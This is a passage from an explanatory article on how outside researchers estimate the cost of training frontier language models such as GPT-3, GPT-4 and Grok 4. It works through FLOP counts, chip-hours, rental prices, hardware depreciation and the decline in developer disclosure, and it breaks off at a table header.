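# What it costs to train frontier language models, from GPT-3 onward, and who can afford to build them

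## What a training cost figure counts

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models by running an enormous body of text through thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Estimates of the computing cost range from a few million dollars for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to tens of millions for GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

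Developers rarely publish what a model cost to train. Most of the available figures are estimates by outside researchers, based on the computation used and the price of the chips. These estimates also depend on how cost is defined. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the main study of the subject, puts GPT-4 at $40 million by one definition and $800 million by another, and both figures are sound.

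### How computation turns into a model

A model's predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words and fragments of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares that prediction with the token that follows, computes a penalty called the loss, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, before moving to the next batch of text. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens in runs of more than 100 days. The length of a run probably has a limit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, sees economic reasons against going beyond about nine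 months. A developer who needs more computation than that allows has to use more or faster chips.

The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of parameters and tokens. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The chips are accelerators, processors built for machine learning, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Training runs fall well short of the peak, partly because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilization. The developers of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from an international research collaboration, got about 150 trillion FLOP/s out of each A100, a utilization of 48 percent.

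Utilization directly affects cost, because whoever owns or rents a chip pays for its time however much work the chip does. Cost is therefore usually counted in chip-hours, each being one accelerator chip in use for one hour. Halving utilization doubles the chip-hours needed to train the same model.

Developers keep paying for more computation because it has produced better models, fairly predictably. The loss falls along a curve called a scaling law, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives as L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the training computation, b is a negative number, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. On such a curve, each further ten percent cut in the removable part of the loss multiplies the computation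 by the same factor, so each cut takes more additional computation than the last. A lower loss is only a proxy for usefulness. OpenAI also used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but found that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

Frontier models are those that take the most computation to train at a given time. Cottier and colleagues count a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten most compute-intensive on the day of its release. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can count the parameters of these models but may still not know how much computation went into training them.

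### Four costs of one run

The final training run produces the model that a developer releases. Developers also pay for small trial runs, failed attempts, and sometimes whole models that they never release, so the final run can be a small part of the total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on final runs.

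Different definitions of training cost can give very different figures for the same model. Suppose a company buys 10,000 accelerator chips at $30,000 each, a price that includes each chip's share of the servers and the network that links them. It then trains one model on all 10,000 chips for 100 days, which uses 10,000 × 100 × 24, or 24 million, chip-hours.

**Cloud-price cost** is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price of renting the chips. At $2 an hour, within the $1.50 to $3 range that Denain and Wu assume, the run costs $48 million. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) explain in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that cloud companies charge a flat rate that already covers electricity and networking, so neither has to be added separately. This figure suits someone who would rent the chips, such as a university group or a young company without its own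 cluster. It fits the invented company less well, because that company owns its hardware and doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin.

**Amortized cost** is the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, usually with energy added. After 100 days the company still has 10,000 working chips, and it can train its next model on them. They are worth less than before, mainly because newer chips offer more computing speed per dollar. Cottier and colleagues treat this progress as the main source of depreciation and wear as a minor one. At their rate, a chip loses about 28 percent of its value in a year. If the rate is rounded to 30 percent, the $300 million cluster loses $90 million a year, or about $25 million over the run. Electricity might add $2 million, bringing the total to $27 million. This figure is the starting point for a company that wants to know whether a model's revenue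 will cover the resources it consumed.

**Acquisition cost** is the up-front price of the whole cluster, here $300 million. A developer must raise this much capital before training begins, so it measures the barrier to entry. If the same cluster finished the job in 50 days, the cloud-price and amortized costs would fall by half, but the acquisition cost would still be $300 million. For real frontier models, Cottier and colleagues found that acquisition costs were 10 to 100 times as high as amortized costs.

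**Development cost** is the amortized cost of all the computation for a model, including experiments, plus the pay of the research staff. If trial runs and failures for this one model use as much computation as the final run, computing comes to $54 million. A hundred researchers and engineers working for a year at $300,000 each, including company shares, add $30 million, for a total of $84 million. Of the four figures, this one comes closest to what a new team has to budget, but the amount depends on whether the team rents or buys its hardware. If it rents, computing costs $96 million at the cloud price and the whole project costs $126 million. If it buys, it has to pay the $300 million for the cluster up front, but it keeps the cluster afterwards.

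| Cost | Calculation for the invented company | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-price | 24 million chip-hours × $2 | $48 million | What would it cost to hire the chips for this run? |
| Amortized | 100 days of lost hardware value ($25 million) + energy ($2 million) | $27 million | What did this run use up? |
| Acquisition | 10,000 chips × $30,000 | $300 million | How much capital does it take to start? |
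| Development | 2 × $27 million + $30 million for staff | $84 million | What does the whole project cost? |

Journalists and companies often give a "training cost" without saying which of these they mean. A reader who compares one developer's rental bill with another's hardware purchase could find a sixfold gap between two identical projects. The total outlay is also larger than the development cost that Cottier and colleagues calculate, because they leave out the data center building, its operating staff, training data purchases and loan interest. None of the four figures includes inference, the computation a finished model needs to answer its users.

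### Why outsiders have to estimate

A developer knows its chip-hours, hardware prices and payroll, and if it disclosed them all, anyone could add up the cost of training a model. In 2020 OpenAI still described GPT-3 in a long research paper. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the series, traces how OpenAI's documentation changed after that. The technical report on GPT-4 omitted the amount of computation used in training, and information about later models was spread across launch posts, web pages and system cards (documents about a model's abilities and risks).

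In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The horizontal axis of the report's charts shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so a reader can see that a test model used a thousandth as much but not how much either model used. The competitive motive is plausible, because a rival that knows what worked can skip many of the experiments. But it explains withholding a model's design better than withholding its dollar cost, from which a rival would learn much less.

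Other leading developers also disclose less than they used to. Stanford HAI found in 2026 that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop comes from changes to the index, which replaced more than half of its items, made others stricter and covered a different set of companies. But the 2025 scores alone show that companies disclose little about computing resources. The index has separate items for the compute used in the final run, for compute including experiments, and for the cost of the model, and it lists training compute among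 the subjects on which companies are most opaque. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosure about what went into their models. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, disclose more, but seldom everything. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documents behind 41 such releases and found that only two fully reported the compute used in the final run. Some of the others reported chip-hours or a computing budget, but with too little detail about the method or the stage of training to meet the audit's strict standard. Later releases often disclosed less than earlier ones from the same family, and for compute the audit counted ten losses of information and six gains. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language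 models for the German public sector, likewise found little documentation of compute and energy, with an average score of 11.5 percent across 39 models, though missing energy data accounts for part of that low score. Meta is an exception. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), it publishes the chip-hours and type of chip for each Llama release, so anyone with a rental price list can work out the cloud-price cost.

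Stock market listings are another recent source of cost figures. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai reported their research computing expenses when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic followed with a prospectus in October. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists a computing expense of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of the year. These figures cover a company's spending over a period, so they do not by themselves give the cost of one model. To estimate that cost, an outsider still has to start with the amount of computation used to train the model. Stanford HAI describes three ways to infer this amount when the developer does not report it: from the hardware and how the developer used it, from the model's architecture and the amount of training data, or, where neither is available, from its benchmark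 scores compared with those of models whose computation is known.

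## Estimating how much computation a model took

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. One counts the operations that a model's design requires, and the other works from the chips used and how long they ran. The first method suits GPT-3 because OpenAI published the model's size and the amount of training text. For GPT-4, outsiders have had to rely on reports about the hardware.

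### Counting the operations

For most language models a short formula is enough:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Two come from the forward pass, which produces the prediction. Each parameter multiplies one number, and the program adds the product to a running sum. The other four come from the backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The program works from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it calculates how the loss depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the numbers that entered the layer. It needs the second result for its calculations at the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. If the model goes through the same text twice, the tokens count twice.

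The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the passage. That arithmetic grows with the length of the passage. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent below the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. Most of that model's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5 percent used passages of 131,000. The formula would fall further below the true count for a model trained mainly on very long passages.

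The error can be larger for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, but use only a few of them for each token, so the formula needs the number of parameters active for each token instead of the total. Google's translation model GShard-600B has 619 billion parameters, over three times as many as GPT-3, but uses only 0.25 percent of them for any one token. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) puts its training at 1.33 × 10^22 FLOP, about one twenty-fourth of GPT-3's.

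### Counting the chips

The hardware route needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

The manufacturer's data sheet lists a chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. An estimator who assumes the wrong format will be off by a factor of two from that mistake alone.

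Utilization is usually the least certain input. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent. The guide uses the example of iGPT-L, an image model for which OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of V100 time. (The V100 is the Nvidia chip that preceded the A100.) With a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30 percent, the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Assuming 50 percent would raise it to 1.35 × 10^22.

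Because of this guess, Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever it has the information. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware route to regulators. Regulators need compute estimates because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. They can ask a developer for its chip records, which reveal less about a model's design than parameter and token counts do. These records also cover unusual training methods that would require changes to the short formula. The two routes usually agree within a factor of two, even when an estimator has to guess some of the inputs.

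An estimator has to convert FLOP into chip-hours to find what a run cost. Cottier and colleagues divide the training computation by the speed each chip achieved, which is its peak speed multiplied by utilization. This step requires a utilization figure no matter how the FLOP figure was obtained.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the short formula gives

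6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 is 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations, which differs from the estimate only because of rounding. The amount of computation is about as certain as such figures get, so the remaining unknown is the speed of the chips.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. Soon after the model's release, Li assumed in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an overview for the cloud company Lambda, that each chip would run at 28 trillion FLOP/s, which he got by doubling the V100's peak for 32-bit numbers. The chip also has circuits for matrix arithmetic with a much higher peak, but Li didn't expect training to get their full benefit. Dividing 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP by that 28 trillion gives 1.12 × 10^10 seconds on a single chip, which is 355 years, or about 3.1 million chip-hours.

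In 2021, Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, learned from OpenAI that its V100s had run at a measured 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, which raises the total to about 3.5 million chip-hours. That speed is about 20 percent of the chip's peak of 125 trillion, a utilization well below what the developers of BLOOM later got from the A100. The same study gives a run of 14.8 days on 10,000 chips, but the number of days is calculated from the other figures. If OpenAI had used 5,000 chips, the run would have lasted about a month and the chip-hours would be the same.

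Li's assumption came within about 14 percent of the measured result. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy use of training, ignored utilization and was much less accurate. It used the full peak speed of the fastest V100 version, 130 trillion FLOP/s, and estimated 27,956 chip-days.

| Speed used for GPT-3 | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of peak | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full peak | 130 | 100% | 0.67 million |
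| Li's assumption | 28 | 22% | 3.1 million |
| OpenAI's measurement | 24.6 | 20% | 3.5 million |

All three rows start from the same FLOP count. An estimate based on the top row would be less than a fifth of the true computing cost.

### GPT-4

OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, so most of what outsiders believe about its hardware comes from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), an article in the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis. Patel and Wong gathered their information "from many sources", none of which they name in the introduction. The article's details are behind a paywall, but copies circulate online. One copy, *GPT-4 Tokens*, states that training used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Erben and colleagues also credit the figure of 25,000 chips to Patel and Wong. OpenAI has not confirmed it.

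With the middle of the reported range, 95 days, the run took

25,000 × 95 × 24 = 57 million chip-hours.

The result is 54 million at 90 days and 60 million at 100 days. The type of chip, at least, fits other evidence. Cottier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and date the H100's release to that September, so the A100 was the best chip Nvidia was selling at the time.

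At the chips' peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, 57 million chip-hours would yield 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the implied utilization is about 33 percent, which is within the normal range for a large run. *GPT-4 Tokens* gives nearly the same figure, 32 to 36 percent, and attributes it partly to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model.

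This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI calculated its FLOP estimate from the reported hardware and duration. Dividing the estimate by that hardware's peak output over that time mostly gives back the utilization used to calculate it. Epoch AI's guide lists GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, the loosest of its three grades, because the inputs are secondhand. Later articles that repeat the numbers don't necessarily add independent evidence. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) also gives 90 to 100 days, but it takes that duration from Epoch AI's database.

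The operation count offers another check. Copies of the SemiAnalysis details describe GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion are active for each token, and about 13 trillion training tokens. The formula then gives

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

very close to the 2.15 × 10^25 in the same copies. The reported details are at least consistent with one another, though the FLOP figure may itself have come from this multiplication. The example also shows why the number of active parameters matters. With all 1.8 trillion parameters in the formula, the answer would be 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice what the reported chips could have done at full speed.

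In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) of SemiAnalysis kept the total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and the 90 to 100 days but lowered the number of A100s to about 20,000, without explaining the change. These figures imply about 46 million chip-hours at 42 percent utilization. Both versions are plausible, but the newer one reduces the chip-hours by a fifth, along with any cost estimated from the hardware. The usual figure of 57 million chip-hours is best read as the result of the earlier and more widely cited report.

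### When both routes are closed

For many later models, outsiders know neither the number of parameters and training tokens nor the number of chips and days used for training. Epoch AI then often estimates computation from scores on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report results. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating computation to score, using models whose training computation is known. It then uses the curve to find the amount of computation that corresponds to the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

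Epoch AI tested the method on models with known computation by leaving each out in turn and estimating it from the rest. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2. For Llama 3 405B the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP against a true 3.8 × 10^25. It did worse with DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open-weight model, giving 4.6 times the true amount. The method is likely to overestimate computation for any developer that uses it more efficiently than others do, because it attributes the resulting higher scores to more computation. Newer models pose the same problem, since training methods improve from year to year, so Epoch AI declined to estimate the computation for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores.

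Sometimes the developer's data center gives better evidence. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI looked at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, using satellite images to help judge its size. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. That range works out to 86 million to 396 million chip-hours, which at 30 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers would be roughly 9 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of large models has GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below that range, so the choice of method can change an estimate by a factor of several.

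Estimators also use comparisons with other models. Inflection AI reported that its Inflection-2.5 took 40 percent of GPT-4's computation, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the estimate for GPT-4 is right. Epoch AI rounded this up to 10^25 because the previous Inflection model had used that much and performed worse. Epoch AI has also estimated computation from the cost of training. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI inferred between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Such an estimate is useful for ranking models by computation, but it can't serve as evidence of what the model cost, because it was calculated from the cost.

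### What reinforcement learning adds

The formula with the 6 covers only pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, which is called post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much computation in pretraining as in post-training. Leaving out post-training therefore made estimates about one percent too low.

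That changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, for example in mathematics or programming, and a program or another model scores them. Training then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The count of pretraining tokens doesn't include any of the text the model writes in this phase.

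The reasoning behind the factor of 6 also applies to reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per active parameter. If the model then trains on that token, that takes another six, for a total of eight. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters pretrains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. In reinforcement learning, it generates 5 trillion tokens and trains on all of them, which takes 8 × 100 billion × 5 trillion, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate based only on the parameters and pretraining tokens would miss 40 percent of the total computation.

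The outsider would miss an even larger share of the chip-hours. During reinforcement learning, the model writes text one token at a time, and the chips spend much of each step waiting for the parameters to arrive from memory. Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. At the middle of each range, on H100s running 16-bit arithmetic, the hypothetical model needs about 6.7 million chip-hours for pretraining and 8.9 million for reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning involves less arithmetic.

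The amount of computation used after pretraining varies widely between models, and developers rarely disclose it. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, Epoch AI assumed that the added training took between 1 and 30 percent as much computation as the base model. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports, from the company's own statement, that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used 10 times as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) cites a disclosure by Cursor, a maker of programming tools, that its model Composer 1.5 took more computation in reinforcement learning than in the pretraining of its base model.

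Reinforcement learning also makes benchmark scores a less reliable guide to training computation. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 very likely took less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model, yet GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks. A curve fitted to older models' scores would have suggested that GPT-5 took more. It is also no longer obvious which computation to include. If a large model writes practice material for a smaller one, estimators have no settled rule for whether to count the computation behind that material toward the smaller model, the larger one, or both.

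In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's. The leading developers now disclose so little that a larger run could easily have gone uncounted. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training computation for frontier language models at about fivefold a year since 2020.

Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training compute from hardware rather than from parameters and tokens. It started with what it knew about the hardware used to train Grok 3, made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up the training, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that its estimates of both FLOP and chip-hours are significantly uncertain.

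With 16-bit numbers, Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours could yield at most about 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimated total of 5 × 10^26 implies a utilization of around 56 percent. That is above the usual range for pretraining alone, and the large amount of reinforcement learning should have lowered it. If xAI used 8-bit numbers, the same total would require only 28 percent utilization, which is more plausible. Otherwise, the FLOP estimate is probably too high or the chip-hour estimate too low. The chip-hours matter more than the FLOP for estimating what Grok 4 cost.

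## Pricing the computation by rental rates and by hardware ownership

Estimating the cost of a training run from its chip-hours requires a price per hour. That price can come from cloud companies' rental rates, which give the cloud-price cost, or from what the hardware cost its owner, which gives the amortized cost. For GPT-4, the estimate is about $78 million at rental rates and about $40 million based on ownership. For Google's Gemini Ultra, the rental figure is more than six times the ownership figure.

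### GPT-3 at a rental price

In 2020 Li multiplied his 3.1 million chip-hours for GPT-3 by $1.50, the hourly rate that Lambda charged for a V100:

3.1 million × $1.50 ≈ $4.6 million.

Li had looked for the cheapest three-year reservation on the market, so his price was at the low end of what cloud companies advertised. His estimate of chip-hours was also a little low. OpenAI's measured speed implies 3.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.3 million at his price.

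Both results are estimates of what it would have cost someone else to repeat the run. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, and neither company published the terms.

In 2020, cloud companies also rented out idle chips for less than the reserved price, on condition that they could take them back at short notice. This spot or preemptible capacity is a poor fit for a run the size of GPT-3's, in which thousands of chips must work in sync. If the provider reclaims some of them, the rest have to stop until the developer finds replacements and restarts from a saved copy of the model. The spot price is therefore better treated as a lower limit than as a likely price.

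Sharir and colleagues at AI21 Labs had mentioned the same discount in *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, published in April 2020, a month before GPT-3 appeared, but they worked from cloud companies' list prices. A single run of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of BERT, a Google language model, cost about $80,000, according to their company's internal data. For T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, they used what Google had released to estimate a cost of "well above $1.3 million" a run, and they warned of substantial error bars. GPT-3 has 16 times as many parameters as T5, yet Li's estimate for it is only about three and a half times as high, perhaps partly because he used a rate much lower than the list price.

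### Which hourly rate to use

Advertised prices for the same chip differ widely. According to The Next Platform, a trade publication, Amazon charged $40.96 an hour for a server with eight A100s on demand, with no commitment, and $24.01 if the customer reserved it for a year. Microsoft charged $27.20 and $22.62 for the same terms. Large buyers often paid much less. *The AI Brick Wall*, from the newsletter SemiAnalysis, estimated a price of about $1.50 per A100-hour for clusters of 256 chips, based on a survey of startups and larger companies.

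The choice of rate matters a great deal for GPT-4. Here are its roughly 57 million chip-hours at each price:

| Source of the price | Per A100-hour | Cost of GPT-4's run |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, on demand | $5.12 | $292 million |
| Microsoft, on demand | $3.40 | $194 million |
| Amazon, one-year reservation | $3.00 | $171 million |
| Microsoft, one-year reservation | $2.83 | $161 million |
| SemiAnalysis survey | $1.50 | $86 million |
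| Stanford HAI's 2024 estimate | $1.37 | $78 million |
| SemiAnalysis article on GPT-4 | $1.00 | $57 million |

The $1 rate comes from Patel and Wong's article on GPT-4, which the investment platform Longport (2023) summarized. Longport gives the cost of the run as $63 million, slightly more than the $60 million calculated from the article's other figures. Running 25,000 chips for 100 days takes 60 million chip-hours, which cost $60 million at that rate.

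The $78 million estimate appears in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. The report gives only the total, and the figure of $1.37 per chip-hour is that total divided by 57 million chip-hours. Cottier and Rahman of Epoch AI led the report's cost research and reused the rental estimates in their own study a few months later, so the two publications don't independently confirm each other.

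Cottier and Rahman needed a rule that would work for dozens of models, most of whose developers had not said what they paid. They collected old Amazon, Microsoft and Google price lists from the Internet Archive. For each model they chose the cloud company that the developer most likely used, which meant Google Cloud for Google's own laboratories and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI. They estimated when the developer had obtained the hardware by subtracting the length of the training run, plus two months for preparation, from the model's publication date. They then looked for the price that the cloud company charged around that date for the chip used in training, with a three-year commitment.

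Often that exact price didn't exist, so they used the price of the same chip from the same company at another date or, if there was none, from another company. Where a company published no three-year rate, they estimated one from its usual discount. Even with these substitutions and estimates, only 48 of the 138 large models they considered had enough public information for a cost estimate.

Cottier and colleagues used the three-year rate even though no developer trains one model for three years. They had asked several cloud companies for quotes and found that prices were negotiable, sometimes far below the published ones. They concluded that the three-year rate was, on average, the closest to what a developer would be quoted even for a shorter commitment. The table supports them in GPT-4's case, since their rate is close to what SemiAnalysis heard from buyers and less than half of any on-demand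 price.

Their dating rule fits GPT-4 less well. OpenAI published the model in March 2023, so subtracting three months for the training run and two for preparation gives October 2022. But OpenAI finished training in August 2022. The error probably matters little, because Cottier and colleagues had few prices to choose from and those prices changed slowly.

However, large customers don't always pay less than the list price. SpaceX, which owns xAI, disclosed in a stock market filing in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month to use xAI's Colossus data centers, which house more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. That is nearly $8 per chip-hour, which the online publication Live in the Future calculated was about double Amazon's on-demand price for an H100 and more than triple the market average. This somewhat overstates the difference, because some of the chips are newer and faster than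 the H100. Either party can also end the contract on 90 days' notice, which a cloud company would normally charge extra for. Even so, an estimate based on a three-year list price would have been far below Anthropic's bill. The rule that Cottier and Rahman used for models up to 2023 assumes that large customers can bargain, and they may not be able to in a shortage.

### What an owner's hardware loses during a run

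Cottier and colleagues' ownership method has four steps, and GPT-4 can serve as the example for all of them. The first is to find what a chip cost together with its share of the equipment around it:

acquisition cost per chip = chip price × chip-to-server factor × server-to-cluster factor

Accelerator chips work inside servers, which also contain ordinary processors, memory and the connections between neighboring chips. To find the chip-to-server factor, Cottier and colleagues compared the price of Nvidia's eight-chip server with that of eight separate chips. The server cost 1.66 times as much for the A100, 1.69 times for the V100 and 1.54 times for the older P100. They used the average for all other chips, including Google's.

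The server-to-cluster factor adds the network that joins thousands of servers. In a cluster design that Nvidia published for the H100, the network takes about 19 percent of the total cost and the servers take the other 81 percent. Dividing 100 by 81 gives a factor of 1.23. The A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020, so

$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600 per chip.

At that price, 25,000 chips cost about $770 million. Cottier and colleagues put the acquisition cost at $800 million, which is the same figure rounded to one significant digit. The server prices are for Nvidia's ready-to-use line. Builders of very large clusters tend to buy a more customizable line, but the researchers found very little about its prices.

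The second step is to reduce that price to what the hardware was worth when training began:

start value = acquisition cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The 0.14 is the yearly growth in computing speed per dollar, in orders of magnitude. That is a factor of 10^0.14, or 1.38, so a year-old chip is worth about 72 percent (1/1.38) of its original price. Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, and Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery. A 95-day run that ended in August 2022 would have begun around May of that year, about 1.74 years after delivery. By then each chip was worth 57 percent of its original price, or about $17,500.

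The third step is to calculate how much of that value the run used up:

amortized hardware cost = start value × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours, so the fraction turns 57 million chip-hours into about 6,500 chip-years. The last two terms multiply to 0.322, the rate at which hardware loses value per year at the start of the run. (The natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, converts a rate in powers of ten into an ordinary one.) For GPT-4,

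$17,500 × 6,500 × 0.322 ≈ $37 million.

This formula assumes that the chips lose value in a straight line, although the decline gradually slows. Using the exact curve would give about $35 million. Cottier and colleagues accept the small error because the straight-line formula needs only the total chip-hours, which outsiders can estimate more often and more reliably than the number of chips and the number of days separately.

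The last step is to add electricity:

energy cost = chip-hours × maximum power per chip × average share of maximum × data center overhead × electricity price

Cottier and colleagues assume that Nvidia hardware draws 75 percent of its rated maximum on average, and that cooling and power distribution add 10 percent in the data centers of the largest cloud companies. An A100 with its share of the server has a maximum of about 0.8 kilowatts. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American industrial price at the time, the run used

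57 million × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.08 ≈ $3 million

of electricity. Together with the hardware, that makes $40 million, which agrees with the study's figure.

The same steps give a much smaller amount for GPT-3. A V100 cost $11,458 in 2018, or about $23,800 with its share of the server and network. By early 2020, about 57 percent of that value remained, as in the previous calculation. The hardware lost about $1.8 million in value over the 3.5 million chip-hours of training, and electricity adds perhaps $100,000. The total is less than half of what Li's method gives for the same number of chip-hours.

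### Why the cluster cost 20 times as much as the run

GPT-4's training run used up about $37 million of the value of a cluster bought for $770 million, or a little under 5 percent of the purchase price. The run lasted a quarter of a year, during which the hardware lost about 8 percent of its remaining value. The cluster had already lost some $330 million on paper between the summer of 2020 and the spring of 2022, before the run began, and none of that loss counts toward GPT-4's cost.

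Leaving out the earlier depreciation is reasonable if the chips spent those two years on other work. But nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft knows when the companies installed them. If Microsoft bought the A100s shortly before the run, none of their cost can be assigned to earlier work. Cottier and colleagues list a price of $12,500 for the A100 in 2022, only 17 percent less than in 2020, while the depreciation formula implies a fall of nearly half over two years. With new chips at the 2022 price, the hardware part of GPT-4's cost rises from about $37 million to about $54 million, while the cost of the cluster falls from about $770 million to about $640 million.

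The depreciation rate has only a modest effect on the hardware cost. Epoch AI, which maintains a database of machine learning hardware, has since estimated that leading chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, somewhat slower than the 38 percent behind the 0.14 figure. At the slower rate, GPT-4's chips would have kept 63 percent of their value until training began, so they had more value to lose, but they would have lost it more slowly during the run. These effects partly cancel, and the hardware cost falls only from $37 million to $33 million.

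Broken chips could speed up depreciation. Cottier and colleagues left them out after looking at BLOOM, whose developers trained on 384 A100s and saw one or two failures a week. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the chips would have lasted 3.7 years on average. Nvidia also repairs or replaces defective chips under warranty.

### Where the money goes

An advantage of the ownership method is that it divides the cost into parts. Across the frontier models in the study, the accelerator chips themselves account for less than half of it. GPT-4 is close to the average:

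| Part of the cost | Average of frontier models | GPT-4, worked as above |
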